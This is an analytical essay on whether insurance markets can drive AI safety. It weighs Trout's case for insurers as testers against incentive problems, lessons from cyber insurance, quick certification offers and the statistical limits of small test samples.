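An ordinary auditor keeps its fee even if the product later fails, but an insurer must pay claims. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that this gives insurers a strong reason to test well and demand safeguards. He now works at AIUC, though he did the research before joining. His best example is nuclear power, where insurers with very little data estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. That proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one per 20,000. AI risk should be easier to estimate in one respect, because testers can try, at little cost, to make a live product fail.

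A buyer should first check whose money is at risk. Leung and colleagues describe AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that arranges policies for other insurers, and those insurers bear the losses. The insurers may stop working with AIUC if the AI agents it certifies fail too often, but by then AIUC will have collected its fees. A buyer should ask what share of each claim AIUC pays itself.

Insurers also pay only for harm that leads to a claim, which is a small part of the total. If nobody traces an injury to a wrong drug in a note, it costs the insurer nothing. Even when patients do sue, careful testing may cost the insurer more than it saves. Suppose an extra $50,000 of testing would cut the yearly chance of a $2 million claim from 2% to 1%. That saves the insurer $20,000 a year on average, so it would lose money by paying for the testing on a one-year policy. Trout accepts that insurers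 sometimes find lawyers a better investment than safety, and wants disclosure laws and clearer liability to correct this.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurance to repeat the disappointments of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical detail, because brokers and clients disliked anything more intrusive. They mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, and firms that improved their security often saved nothing. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and require proven controls. This is a fair point, but insurers took more than twenty years to make these changes.

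Pressure for quick assessments already exists in AI. Klaimee, a start-up, advertises insurance, evaluation and certification in under 24 hours, based on public data, 30 questions and more than 100 test prompts. If an agent passed all of 100 independent prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 3%.

Claims data is still too limited for a low premium to be a precise measure of safety. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, by Rosanes, describes a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had AI-related losses. That shows that losses happen, but not how often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by AIUC and outside co-authors, lists incident data, standards and pricing among the infrastructure that the industry still has to build.

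Insurers could usefully compare claims against certified and uncertified agents. If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones had a claim each year, an insurer would need about 1,100 policies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year. Finding a difference still wouldn't prove that certification reduced claims, since careful vendors may be more likely to seek it.

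Munich Re's aiSure ties money to accuracy more directly. The insurer and the vendor agree on a performance target, and the policy pays if the product falls below it, so the vendor can offer its customers a guarantee. If the vendor guaranteed no more than one wrong drug per 1,000 notes, the contract would also have to say who grades the notes and how many they grade. The hospital's monthly sample of 50 notes would usually contain no wrong drugs even if the true rate were ten times the guaranteed maximum.
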